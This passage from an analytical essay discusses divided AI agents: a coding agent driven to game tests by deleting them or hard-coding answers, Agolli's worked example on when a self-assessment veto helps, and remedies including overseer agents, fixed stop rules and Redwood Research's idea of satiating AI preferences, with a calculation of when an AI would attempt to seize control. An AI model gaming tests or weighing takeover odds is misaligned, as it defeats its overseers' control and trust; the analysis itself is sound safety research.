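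Huck's society lost control of him, and that was a good thing. Outside control is only as good as the purposes it serves, so the four cases cannot settle whether an agent ought to obey. But a developer whose agent disobeys can't assume that it resembles Huck, because a compulsion can also override a judgement and may look the same from outside. Telling the coding agent that the tests are out of date, as in the akrasia test described earlier, would help to distinguish the two. If the agent is then no longer reluctant to delete them, its reluctance was a response to something that matters. If it is still reluctant, the reluctance is probably just a habit.

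### A reliable critic that is wrong in the disputed cases

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, asks a similar question about epistemic akrasia, in which an agent keeps a belief that it judges its evidence doesn't justify. In his example, an agent studies a software library's source code and correctly infers that one function has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't find an error, and the warning is misleading here. Agolli uses "self-assessment" for the part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified. The self-assessment accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the flaw exists.

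It seems natural to build in a veto, so that the agent withdraws any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Consistency would not justify this, because the agent could also become consistent by keeping the conclusion and giving up the criticism. The best argument for the veto is practical. Suppose that the self-assessment warns against 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. Agolli gives one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, subtracts one for keeping an ill-founded one, and gives nothing for withdrawing either. Keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800, while withdrawing everything scores 0. An agent that cannot tell which warnings are misleading should therefore obey them all.

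However, the process that keeps or drops conclusions might use information that the self-assessment can't. Agolli calls such an agent dissociated. In his example, an internal signal accompanies 95 of the 100 well-founded conclusions but only 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present scores 95 − 45 = 50, which is more than it would score by obeying every warning.

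In the example, the self-assessment approves a conclusion only when it has a separate cue, such as a favourable result from a fallible check.

| Signal used to keep conclusions | Cue used to assess them | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, approving 40 well-founded conclusions and rejecting 880 ill-founded ones. But a veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases in the table's second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those cases, so a veto would throw out 57 well-founded conclusions along with 44 ill-founded ones, and the score would fall from 50 to 37. A critic can be very reliable overall and still be wrong in most of the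 cases where it would overrule the agent, because in those cases another source of information supports the conclusion.

The criticism is still useful. Suppose reporting a conclusion to other investigators also gains one point if it is good and loses one if it is bad, and that checking it first subtracts 0.2 points but catches every bad conclusion. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13, while checking them all scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 conclusions that pass the self-assessment would lower the score, since only one of them is bad. So the agent does best by keeping the disputed conclusions and checking them before reporting them.

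Agolli compares this agent with an auditing agent that concludes that an invoice was paid twice because two entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The auditing agent correctly judges its conclusion unjustified but keeps it, when it should withdraw it. Both agents believe something they judge unjustified, but they need opposite repairs, so developers can't find the right repair just by looking at the conflict. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent may learn to approve whatever it already believes instead of learning to reason better.

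He proposes instead a principle he calls Comparative Authority, under which a negative self-assessment gives an agent reason to re-examine a conclusion. The assessment should force the agent to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that giving assessments this power makes the agent better at telling sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Self-assessments can have more power over actions, so an agent may reasonably keep a belief it has criticised and still postpone an irreversible act until someone has checked.

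The result depends on the scoring. If each ill-founded conclusion subtracted 1.5 points and nothing else changed, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions would score 57 − 66 = −9, and the veto would be the better rule. In the billing program, a wrong belief about the fault could lead to thousands of wrong bills, so a user might reasonably want the veto even if it discarded more good conclusions than bad ones.

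Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that any current system is dissociated in his sense. He cites a study in which a classifier used a model's internal activity to separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. But bad reasoning can still produce a correct answer, and the worked example requires a signal that tracks good reasoning. No one has shown that such a signal both determines which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning and is unavailable to the model when it assesses itself.

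He proposes tests for both gaps. Researchers could change the signal and see whether the model keeps different conclusions while its self-assessment stays the same. Using the same set of investigations, they could also compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment with access to the signal. A further test would check whether training had changed the model's assessment or only what it reports.

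### Remedies and what each assumes

Besides self-binding and closer management of helpers, developers have several ways to deal with a drive, the most direct of which is to train it away. For the coding agent, this would mean new training tasks with checks that catch every trick. Huang and colleagues found that training aimed at a model's measured weaknesses lowered its failure rates while preserving its general performance. To train a drive away, developers must be able to recognise it whenever it appears. If they penalise only the tricks they notice, the agent may learn to avoid those tricks but keep the drive. They also need to know that the drive is harmful, since training away the agent's reluctance to delete files, for example, would remove a safeguard.

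A separate agent could check what the first one does. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built an overseer that intercepts an agent's plans before it carries them out. It checks each plan against a minimum ethical standard that always applies and against sets of rules that the user has chosen, each with an adjustable strictness from 1 to 5. On standard tests, it reduced a score for harmful output by up to 98.3%. These tests used harmful requests from users, so they don't show that the overseer could stop a drive within the agent itself. A drive might change the next command after the overseer had approved an honest plan, so the overseer would have to check commands as well as plans. Agolli's example suggests also measuring how often the overseer is right when it would overrule the agent.

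A simple fallback is a fixed mechanism that can overrule the planner, such as a rule that stops the coding agent whenever it tries to change a test file. The mechanism has no goals of its own, and it works the same way whether the planner, the drive or both oppose the user. But it works only if people can describe the danger simply and in advance. This is the problem of requisite variety again, since the rule would stop the agent from deleting a test but not from writing the expected answers into the program. A broader rule that stopped every edit would make the agent useless. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since enforcing alignment usually reduces what a system can do.

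*Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) tests a partly similar mechanism. The researchers trained models to write a short cue to stop or continue their reasoning, which an outside program could replace. They swapped 100 cues of each kind to see whether the models followed the replacements, and report that the models learned only the stop cue in the specific way intended. An outside program may therefore be able to end a model's reasoning, but in a divided agent this could make things worse by leaving the next act to the drive. A fallback for the coding agent would have to stop the command itself.

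Another option is to satisfy the drive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended AI preferences to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone might steal if they had no other way to eat. If an AI wants a high score, developers can give it one after every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. They could do this in a separate copy of the network, so that the reward doesn't affect the model in use. Otherwise, the reward might strengthen the drive, as relief strengthened the smoker's craving.

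Developers would find out how much payment is enough by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, for instance, a 99% chance of getting whatever it wants most among things that are cheap to provide. They would adjust the payment until the AI was indifferent. In theory, an AI whose unintended preferences were all cheap to satisfy would then try to seize control only if it was very confident of success. If it was 90% sure that developers would keep their promise to pay, it would need a chance of success above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

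This remedy makes strong assumptions about the agent. The AI has to reveal what it wants and trust the developers to provide it, and its other aims have to be good. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and harmful. Once developers satisfy the easy part, the AI acts mainly on the harmful part, although it would still be reluctant to risk getting caught and losing what they give it. But if the pull towards a high score is the coding agent's only fault, satisfying it would leave an honest planner in charge. Redwood Research also expects the method to stop working once AIs become far more powerful than people.

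In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of this kind, which may be true or may be what it predicts people want to hear. Satisfying the drive could also make an agent less persistent, since the wish for reward may be what keeps it trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. Redwood Research thinks a little further training might fix this but could also make the agent harder to satisfy. A learned habit of deleting failing tests might continue even when the drive is satisfied, because a habit can persist after its result has lost its value, as the rats' lever pressing did.
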